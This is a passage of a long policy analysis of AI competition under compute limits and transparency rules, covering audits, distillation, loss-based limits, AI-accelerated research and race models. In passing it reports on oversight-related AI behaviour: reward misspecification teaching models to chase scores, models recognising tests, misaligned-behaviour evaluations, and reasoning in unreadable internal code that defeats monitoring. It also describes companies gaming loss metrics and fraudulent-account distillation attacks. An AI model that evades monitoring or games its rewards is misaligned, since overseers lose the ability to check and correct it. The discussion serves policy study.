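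As an evaluator, Cotra predictably wants much more openness, but this is a first-hand account of what the companies would allow. A law could give auditors a right to ask about training, and Anthropic has already promised employee-level access, which goes further than a questionnaire. Such access still wouldn't reveal A's methods to B unless an auditor broke the agreement or later went to work for B. That risk gives companies a reason to keep auditors away from their best ideas.

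### Letting rivals use internal models

Internal model transparency, proposed after the laboratory employees' statement of July 2026, would help B directly. A developer that lets its own researchers use a new model would also have to serve that model to researchers at rival developers. The weights would stay on the owner's machines, and the owner wouldn't have to explain how it made the model.

If Anthropic had the best coding model and Google DeepMind had the best model for scientific research, Anthropic could currently use its coding model to speed up its own work on science and overtake DeepMind there. Under the rule, DeepMind's researchers could use the same coding model. If they also had better scientific data, they could combine the two and stay ahead, because Anthropic would get no access to the data. The rule removes a company's advantage in models but not its advantage in data, so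 it could favour a company that is behind in coding. The rule is also meant to weaken the incentive to race towards automated AI research.

Anthropic's treatment of OpenAI shows what the rule would change. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access to Claude after finding that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products, but that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. If a company can legally refuse a rival access to models it sells to the public, it can certainly withhold unreleased ones. The proposed rule would prevent it from withholding either kind from a developer on the list, at least while the company's own researchers were using the model.

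If a rule required AI companies to give outsiders access to the models their own researchers use, a reluctant company could evade it in several ways. It could give outsiders a weaker version of the model, or the same version with less computing time per problem. An inspector could compare the two versions on the same tasks, but would first need to know exactly what the internal researchers use. The company could also charge outsiders a prohibitive price. A regulator might insist that outsiders pay the same price as internal researchers, but companies don't normally bill their own researchers, so someone would have to calculate that price.

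A compute limit makes the price harder to judge. If A's chips are scarce, every hour that B's researchers spend on A's model takes chips away from A's own work or its paying customers, and a high price may simply reflect this. An inference floor would make the price easier to judge. B's researchers are outside customers, so serving them would presumably count towards A's minimum, and A would have to use those chips for outside customers anyway. A regulator would have to settle how much capacity A must offer, since a rule that only requires A to serve the model could leave B with a few minutes a day.

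The rule also needs to specify which companies it covers. A short list of today's leaders would protect them from newcomers, who couldn't use any of the internal models, while a long list would give more people the chance to misuse a powerful unreleased system. The rule needs to define internal use too, because a developer saves many intermediate versions of a model during training and could call a useful one an experiment for months. Researchers who can question A's best model at length might distil it, unless the rule forbids this and somebody checks.

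Supporters argue that the proposal would be far easier to enforce than a requirement to publish all research. Inspectors would not have to watch a company's data centres, only confirm that any model in general use inside the company was also available to outsiders. Supporters concede that any rule on internal models requires more technical skill than the US government now has, and that helping companies catch up could speed up AI overall in the short term. A rule that applied only in the US would also leave Chinese developers free to keep their models private.

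### Publishing nearly all research

Total research transparency, the AI Futures Project's preferred design, would reveal developers' training recipes. The group wants this mainly to improve decisions. If outsiders can check the evidence, governments don't have to rely on advice from the companies they regulate. Transparency would also let rivals catch up, which the group wants because it would spread power among more companies and countries.

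The design separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run only approved, finished models. Customers can send in any request, but only verified model outputs may come out, so that nobody can smuggle out the weights. Research data centres handle training and experiments, and AI systems that help with AI research also have to run there. Companies still own and operate their research centres, but several companies' centres share a campus, where American and Chinese auditors check that each company logs its work.

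The logs go into two internal databases. One is sealed, even to the company's own researchers, and holds the weights, the model's internal activity as it runs, some training data and some of the numerical settings for training. The other holds everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. Only people physically inside the research centre can read this second database directly, but anyone may request material from it. A third database, which is public, records all information that enters or leaves the centre, including what outsiders ask for.

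Data may leave the centre at about one megabyte a second. Bidders compete for this capacity in a continuous auction, but whatever the winner takes out also appears in the public database, so a company can't buy a secret for its exclusive use. At one megabyte a second, the code for a new training method takes a few seconds to transfer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take nearly twelve days even if it used all the capacity. A transfer that slow could be noticed but is still possible, so the limit works only if somebody also inspects what leaves. The group describes the limit as one layer of defence.

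Outsiders could also buy compute inside the research centres and get the same access as the developer's researchers. They could run experiments on a half-trained model, watch its loss fall during training, or have an AI system analyse the internal records. This would matter a lot to B, because written descriptions often leave out the detail that makes a method work, and B's staff could test the method on A's model. If a compute limit were also in force, a regulator would have to decide whether those experiments counted against A's allowance or B's. If they counted against B's, copying A would use up research compute that B is already short of.

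### How much knowledge would get out

The AI Futures Project compares this design with two more secretive ones and roughly estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Design | What may leave the research data centres | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not weights or other sealed material | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports with redactions, weights on their way to inference centres, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
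| Algorithmic security | Only weights on their way to inference centres; researchers and auditors stay on site | About 14% |

The estimates depend on what AI progress consists of. A better model architecture spreads easily but a huge collection of training data doesn't, so about a third of progress doesn't spread even when nearly all research is public. Under filtered transparency, researchers regularly leave the site, and the group expects that they would report most of the algorithms to their governments. Algorithmic security prevents these leaks by keeping researchers on site, which would be hard on them and would leave outsiders unable to supervise the work. The group says it has no security expertise and would welcome forecasts from experts, including estimates of how quickly the leaks would happen.

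If a 67% leak let B immediately use two-thirds of A's one-year lead in methods, B would still be four months behind, which is worth a factor of about 1.4 in compute. A's total advantage would fall from a factor of 12 to a little under six, and most of what remained would come from its chips. This assumes that the leaked part of A's knowledge is as valuable as the part that stays secret.

The group is instead concerned with how much would leak to a covert project, perhaps one run by a government. It estimates that publication would leak only 20 percentage points more than the filtered design. The difference could be much larger for a law-abiding rival like B, which can read a published method the same day but may never hear what a researcher tells a foreign government. The group gives no figure for present-day secrecy, when employees already carry ideas between companies, so its estimates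 can't show how much B would gain compared with now.

### What would stay private

Even under total research transparency, A would keep its weights. B could learn how A made its model and run experiments on it in A's research centre, but to sell something similar it would have to train its own. A significant part of the training data and some of the training settings would also stay hidden in the sealed database. Neither the public nor A's own researchers could see customer data. A could no longer hide a clever training method, but it could still have better records of how people use its products.

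Other knowledge would be technically public but still hard to use. The group cites large libraries of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, software designed together with a particular chip, and methods that work only at very large scale. B could read about a method of the last kind but have too few chips to benefit from it. Experienced staff also know which experiments aren't worth trying, and much of that knowledge never gets logged.

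The rules on what companies must publish and what they may keep secret would therefore affect what they invest in. If A must publish a new training algorithm but may keep secret a dataset that achieves much the same thing, it has good reason to build the dataset. The AI Futures Project wants regulation to steer companies towards progress that doesn't spread easily, because covert projects would gain less from it, but B would also gain less.

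## What would still make one model better than another

If a government gave firms A and B the same number of research chips and made both publish their training methods, their next models would still differ. A would have more training tasks, more experienced staff and a stronger model to help with its research, and it could keep using whatever it had built with 4 million chips before the rules began. Some of these advantages would fade within a year or two, but others would matter more than before because the companies would no longer differ in chips or published methods.

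### What A would still have

Reinforcement learning depends on environments. Each one combines a task, the tools a model may use and a grader that scores its attempts. For example, an environment might contain a faulty program, a computer to repair it on and tests that the repaired program should pass. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Quality also matters, because one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the job. If A had to publish its methods but could keep its environments private, B would learn how to make good ones but might need years to make as many.

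Junior research scientists already earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic still pay about twice as much after adjusting for purchasing power. A chip limit would probably push salaries up further, because a company that can't buy more chips can still hire people who make better use of the ones it has. If a company runs experiments on 100,000 chips, a researcher who can predict which tenth of the experiments will fail saves it the equivalent of 10,000 chips.

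Experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down, but rivals can often work these out once they know a result is possible. Google DeepMind released little information about AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers built their own versions within months, some with several times less training compute. Published methods would shorten this delay, though B would still have to get each method working on its own systems.

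A could also benefit from compute it spent before the rules, because a limit on future training doesn't take away its finished models. Suppose A's last model took four times as much compute as any company may now use for one. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, it would take two halvings, or 16 months, before anyone could match that model under the limit. It would take longer if the limit also slowed the discovery of better methods. In the meantime, A could put the old model through more reinforcement learning, distil it into cheaper models and use it for research.

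### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether developers with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. These developers can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. If both learn to train a model with half the compute, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

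Epoch AI doubts that developers with few chips can innovate more than the leaders. Scarcity does push these developers to use compute efficiently, and a risky experiment uses less compute when the training run is small. DeepSeek, for example, reduced the memory a model needs to read a long text, and developed a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute because it doesn't need the usual second model to estimate progress. But the leaders spend most of their compute on experiments, so they can try more ideas, and some inventions save more compute at larger scales. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer all came from OpenAI or Google.

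Copying is faster than inventing, as happened with o1, but B would have to start a new training run after learning the method. If that takes three months, A has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. The leaders can also copy from the poorer developers, especially those that publish. A duty to publish would therefore help B more than A mainly because A has more to reveal.

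Distillation looks more useful. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on a set of graduate-level science questions and more than a hundredfold on a set of maths problems. Epoch AI suspects that such large savings apply only to narrow skills. Its evidence on broader ability is patchy but suggests that distillation can still cut the compute needed by several times. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI made by distillation, only about 56% of the time.

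Much of the skill disappears if the student model is too small. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on a difficult maths competition. A distilled model with 32 billion scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind, and they probably still need their own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

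Epoch AI guesses that, overall, distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Firm B's gap is only fourfold, so distillation might close it, at least in the skills B chose to copy. That assumes A lets B question its best model, but A could sell only weaker models or serve only customers it trusts.

### The gap between open and closed models

Many open-weight models come from Chinese developers with fewer chips, so their lag behind closed models is a running measure of how fast followers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

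| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, and the best closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. Amazon's model was about three months further behind than Kimi, even though Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot. Amazon may not have given many of those chips to Ergo, but owning chips is evidently not enough to produce a leading model.

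How far open-weight models lag depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on computer security alone and found the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, more than half a year behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months for the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure shows a larger lag than Raschka's latest one.

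*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between developers that repeatedly opens and closes. It divides the history of language models into three periods, when progress came first from larger models, then from reasoning and then from agents. At the start of each period, one developer made an advance that put it ahead. The others worked out what it had done and caught up, and each time open-weight models took about half as long as the time before. Three periods are few for a trend, and the result depends on the models and tests chosen for each. If the pattern holds, transparency would further shorten the time it takes to catch up, which is already falling.

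All these measures start from the day a closed model became public, so they miss any time the company had it before then. In December, Anthropic published scores for several internal models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best internal model from November scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic's best scores had risen by a little over three points a month since June, so the internal model was about two months ahead.

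DeepSeek and Moonshot offer partial evidence of how developers compete with few chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. OpenAI's o1 perhaps took ten times as many, though that figure is a guess. R1 came out about four months after o1. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that this kind of training worked, and it needed less compute because it didn't have to repeat OpenAI's failed experiments. A developer with a tenth of the compute and no such example to follow could fall further behind.

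Chinese developers may have had more direct help too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic concludes that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that chip controls don't work.

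The alleged distillation of Claude could explain more of MiniMax's progress than of DeepSeek's. Epoch AI thinks that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from Claude. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were as long on average as MiniMax's, it collected a little over 1 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model. DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers, which could be valuable in smaller quantities, but so few exchanges can hardly account for most of what DeepSeek has achieved.

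The Chinese record is also a poor test because these companies could rent or smuggle chips, so nobody knows exactly how tight their compute limit was. Under the hypothetical rules, they could no longer distil the models of an unrestricted leader, but they could read the leaders' methods. The record doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### Limiting one stage of training

Developers have already shifted effort from one stage of training to another without any law requiring it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how they made little further progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4 and turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. Using OpenAI's own figures, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining scores hardly changed in the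 nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all the progress in that time came from later training.

Those figures come from a proposal to limit pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most training techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of learning to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to report perplexity and agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that the essay gives no level for the first limit and no starting date.

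Perplexity is an attractive yardstick because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, when the model may not yet be able to do much damage. OpenAI's log-perplexity (its pretraining loss) fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it was falling by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since.

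Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table uses the figures reported by 机器之心. The two companies measured loss on different data, so an OpenAI figure can't be compared with an Anthropic one. The capability scores all use Anthropic's version of the index.

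| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The index has risen by about 16.6 points a year at the frontier, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Two companies just inside such a limit could sell very different products.

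Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without harming the finished product. For instance, they could change how quickly weight updates taper off at the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, but a company would have to sell a worse model or lie to the auditors to lower its score on a capability index.

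The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with more intense reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests, four recent models behaved better the larger they were. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan concedes that this evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He also concedes that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor, a problem that worries OpenAI.

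The two positions overlap, because Pachocki also asked for measurements other than loss and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. A loss limit would equalise the base models of firms A and B and leave the firms to compete on reinforcement learning. That takes a great deal of compute and a large library of environments, and A has more of both.

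A compute limit that loosens in stages could give some companies another advantage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's point that laboratories could spend the time between stages finding better ways to train models. When the next stage opened, the company with the best unused methods could pull ahead, unless it had already had to publish them.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula predicted each model's capability score from its release date and the perplexity of its base model. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% confidence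 interval of 35% to 75%. If the result applies to the leading closed models, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov doubts that the 52% estimate of progress at fixed loss would necessarily hold under a real limit. Progress could be faster, because companies would put more money and talent into later training. It could also be slower, because open-weight developers were able to distil closed models that were improving in every way, including pretraining, and that source of improvement would weaken if a limit held all base models back. The estimate also doesn't cover companies that raise their perplexity on purpose. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be as capable as you like.

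### How few chips a new method needs

A cap on research compute might slow the discovery of new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The researchers who introduced the transformer, for example, used a single machine with eight chips that are now very old.

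Half of the 36 innovations would have been possible even if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Half would also have been possible on eight H100 chips. Nine needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation that could be checked without training a whole model. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants strong controls on AI, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

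However, the operations used per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the median project in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. Firm B's 50,000 research chips would be more than enough, even under the tightest percentage rule.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later work of checking that a method still works in a large model, reinforcement learning, and everything the closed laboratories discovered but didn't publish. These omissions probably explain why Barnett finds that a typical discovery takes little compute, while Epoch AI finds that most of the leaders' compute goes to experiments. A successful experiment may need few chips, but a company that wants regular successes has to run many other experiments that fail. A research cap would therefore probably reduce the number of ideas a company can test at full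 scale before it reduces the number of ideas the company has.

A cap on the size of single training runs would do even less. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, even among those that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run, while still needing enormous amounts of compute for experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning.

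### Models that help to build the next model

The advantage most likely to grow is a better AI research assistant. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that AI already speeds up Anthropic's work substantially. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

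Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

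If these numbers are right, AI assistance supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. A company without any such help would advance at about 1.2 times the old pace, and each year it would fall further behind Anthropic by more than eight months of progress at that old pace. Every frontier developer has its own models, so no real rival is in that position. If B could also buy A's best public model for research, it would lack only the extra ability of A's internal model, which for Anthropic was worth about two months in November. The advantage from A's internal model may therefore still be modest, though it would be much larger over a rival that A refused to serve.

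The advantage could also grow quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. With equal research compute, A and B could run similar numbers of AI researchers, but A's would be better at the job.

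Readers can't check METR's main estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions also suggest that Anthropic believes its rivals could still learn something valuable from this material. A duty to publish nearly all research would stop Anthropic from withholding it.

### When the gap closes and when it moves

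When developers had to publish their methods would matter a great deal. Moonshot already matches public models after two or three months, even though their makers keep their methods secret, and a new training run alone can take about that long. If A had to publish a method only when it released the finished model, a rival as quick as Moonshot would gain little. If A had to publish as soon as the method worked, B could start training at the same time as A, and B's delay might almost disappear.

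Slower progress prolongs a lead over a company that relies on its own discoveries, but it would help a company that mainly copies. Suppose B is always three months behind the frontier. When the frontier rises by 16.6 points a year, B's model is about four points behind. If a limit halves that rate, the gap shrinks to about two points, and many customers might not notice the difference.

The gap would probably last where A's advantage comes from something B can't read or rent, such as environments, customer records and the judgement of experienced staff. Internal models would also count, unless the rules gave B access to them.

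How much the gap between A's and B's models changes depends on what the rule limits. A company can respond to a limit on pretraining loss by doing more reinforcement learning, or to a limit on single training runs by running more experiments. A cap on all research compute is harder to escape because it covers both. Even under that cap, A could pay more for people who choose experiments well, and B wouldn't learn which experiment to try next from a published description of an earlier one.

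## The incentive to race when discoveries are shared

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish nearly all frontier research partly because it expects them to race less as a result. It argues that companies hurry to find better training methods because these give them an advantage over their rivals. If a company had to publish a new method at once, its rivals would have it too. The company would have paid for the research without getting ahead, so it would have little reason to hurry.

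The group illustrates this with methods that would let a model reason in its own internal code. Such a model might be more capable, but people could no longer read its reasoning to see whether it was planning something it shouldn't. Many researchers would be sorry to lose this check, yet each company has a reason to work on such methods in case a rival develops them first. If all research were public, a company would see immediately when a rival made a serious attempt, so it could safely leave the idea alone. If it made the attempt itself, its models would become harder to monitor and its rivals would get the method without having to develop it.

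Confidential audits wouldn't have the same effect, because a company could still profit from a method that only government auditors had seen. Once the company had started working on it, it would also have a reason to persuade the government that the method was less dangerous than it sounded.

In this example, publication takes away the profit from a discovery and reassures companies that nobody is secretly ahead. These effects don't always occur together, since a company could reveal its progress but keep its methods secret, or publish a method long after starting to use it.

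The argument also holds only if rivals are allowed to use what they read. A patent makes an invention public but lets its owner stop others from using it for up to 20 years. A government that wanted to remove the advantage would have to stop companies from patenting the methods they publish, or make them license those methods cheaply.

### How much lead time a discovery needs

Suppose a discovery costs a company $60 million and earns it $10 million a month until rivals can use it. The company needs six months of lead time to break even. If it can keep the discovery secret for nine months, it earns $90 million, a profit of $30 million, so it invests. If it has to publish immediately and rivals need three months to put the method to work, it earns only $30 million, so it doesn't invest. Requiring immediate publication can therefore stop the research even if the company keeps some of its lead.

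The result changes if the discovery also brings new customers to the industry. Suppose it enlarges every company's market by $4 million a month for a year. The discoverer then earns $30 million from its lead and $48 million from the larger market, for a total of $78 million, so it invests despite having to publish. Each rival gains $48 million without spending anything, while the discoverer keeps $18 million after costs. Every company would therefore prefer that another do the work, and the discovery may come late because they all wait.

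Publication also makes research cheaper, because a company can build on its rivals' results instead of repeating their experiments. If this cut the cost of the discovery from $60 million to $25 million, a three-month lead would make it profitable even without new customers.

The effect of publication depends on where the $10 million a month comes from. If the company earns it by winning a rival's customers, publication ends most of the gain. If the method saves computing time, the company keeps saving after others learn the method, though competition may force it to pass some of the savings on to customers. A duty to publish should therefore discourage research meant to get ahead of rivals more than research meant to cut costs, and companies would have a strong interest in cutting costs under a compute limit.

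### A race in which nobody can get ahead

Gan (2026) models this argument in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three laboratories pass through a dangerous period that begins with AI that automates the work of machine learning engineers and ends with AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to devote to improving capabilities. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each laboratory takes account of only part of the risk it adds.

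In the baseline version, each laboratory spends half its compute on this research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff, each would spend only 0.06%, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%. Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier. A laboratory that does more research then brings forward everyone's finishing date equally and gains no lead over the others. In this version, the laboratories choose the slow pace even without a common rule.

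The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's illustration of its risk threshold, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the laboratories chose to spend half their compute on research. The model therefore can't show how much of today's speed comes from rivalry. It also leaves out revenue from customers, which is another reason to build better models. Gan adds that in practice publication would be delayed, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the results.

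Incomplete publication could make the race worse. In Gan's baseline, two racing laboratories each use 11% of their compute for capability research, but three each use 50%, because there are more rivals to take the prize from. If publication let a third company reach the frontier but still gave whoever made each discovery a useful head start, all three might race harder than the original two.

### The economics of leaky research

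*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms whose research can also lower each other's costs. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. If a firm does an amount of research x, its cost of making each unit falls by x and its rival's falls by βx. The spillover β ranges from 0, if the rival learns nothing, to 1, if it learns everything.

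A firm's unit cost is A before any research, and the product sells for a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output. Research costs γx²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the one before. When the firms choose separately, each does this much research:

x* = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

The table applies the formula with a − A = 70, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Spillover (β) | Research by each firm | Each firm's spending on research | Fall in each firm's unit cost |
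|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 242 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

Complete sharing halves the research each firm does and cuts its research spending by three-quarters. Yet unit costs fall by as much as under secrecy, because each firm can use the results of both. They fall furthest when half of the benefit of each firm's research leaks to the other. This pattern doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for a, A, b and γ. It supports the claim that sharing weakens the incentive to do research, but it doesn't imply that technology advances more slowly.

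d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's main result is that, if β is above 0.5, firms that compete for customers but decide on their research together do more research than firms that decide separately. They do more because they take account of the benefit to each other. With complete sharing and the numbers above, each firm would do 28 units of research instead of 10. A duty to publish could therefore speed up the field if it led developers to set up joint research projects.

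This model assumes that the two firms' discoveries never overlap. If A and B would have made the same discovery anyway, sharing it gains them nothing, and any fall in research slows progress. The model also leaves out any prize for finishing first and any risk of catastrophe. It is therefore a better guide to how companies would look for cheaper ways to serve customers than to how they would race towards an AI that might put one of them permanently ahead.

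Later work on the same model found cases in which research is a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm invests to protect itself although both would earn more if neither did. *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, by Buccella, Fanti and Gori, shows that differences between the firms' products can remove this dilemma. If publication made AI models more alike, it might partly restore the dilemma.

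### Seeing a rival's progress

Knowing how far a rival has got may make a race more dangerous even if nobody learns the rival's methods. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

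A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model gives the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
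| e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing choose complete safety. If they know only their own capability, a weak team takes a risk by cutting safety, and sometimes both teams are weak. If they know both capabilities, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses safety of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

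Taken literally, this makes a tie the most dangerous position, because tied teams can get ahead only by taking risks. A duty to publish methods would bring companies closer to a tie, but the teams in the model learn only each other's capabilities and can't use each other's methods. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies or discoveries to reduce enmity, and the second row shows that with less enmity, public information can be safer than private. So sharing methods helps if it makes losing less damaging, but may do harm if it only makes the race closer.

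The danger also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this strong assumption by adding luck, so that a small lead improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. Public information is then less risky than private information unless small leads are nearly decisive. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the extra danger when they learn they are close. Today's market for AI models looks more like the case with luck, because customers can switch when a better model comes out. A race to an AI that could rapidly improve itself might be closer to the case where the highest score always wins.

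Another assumption is that each team chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A firm that sees its rival racing can start racing too, and this threat may keep both at a safe pace. If the firms see each other's internal progress only after a delay, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. For example, if safety knowledge advances at half the firms' maximum speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress.

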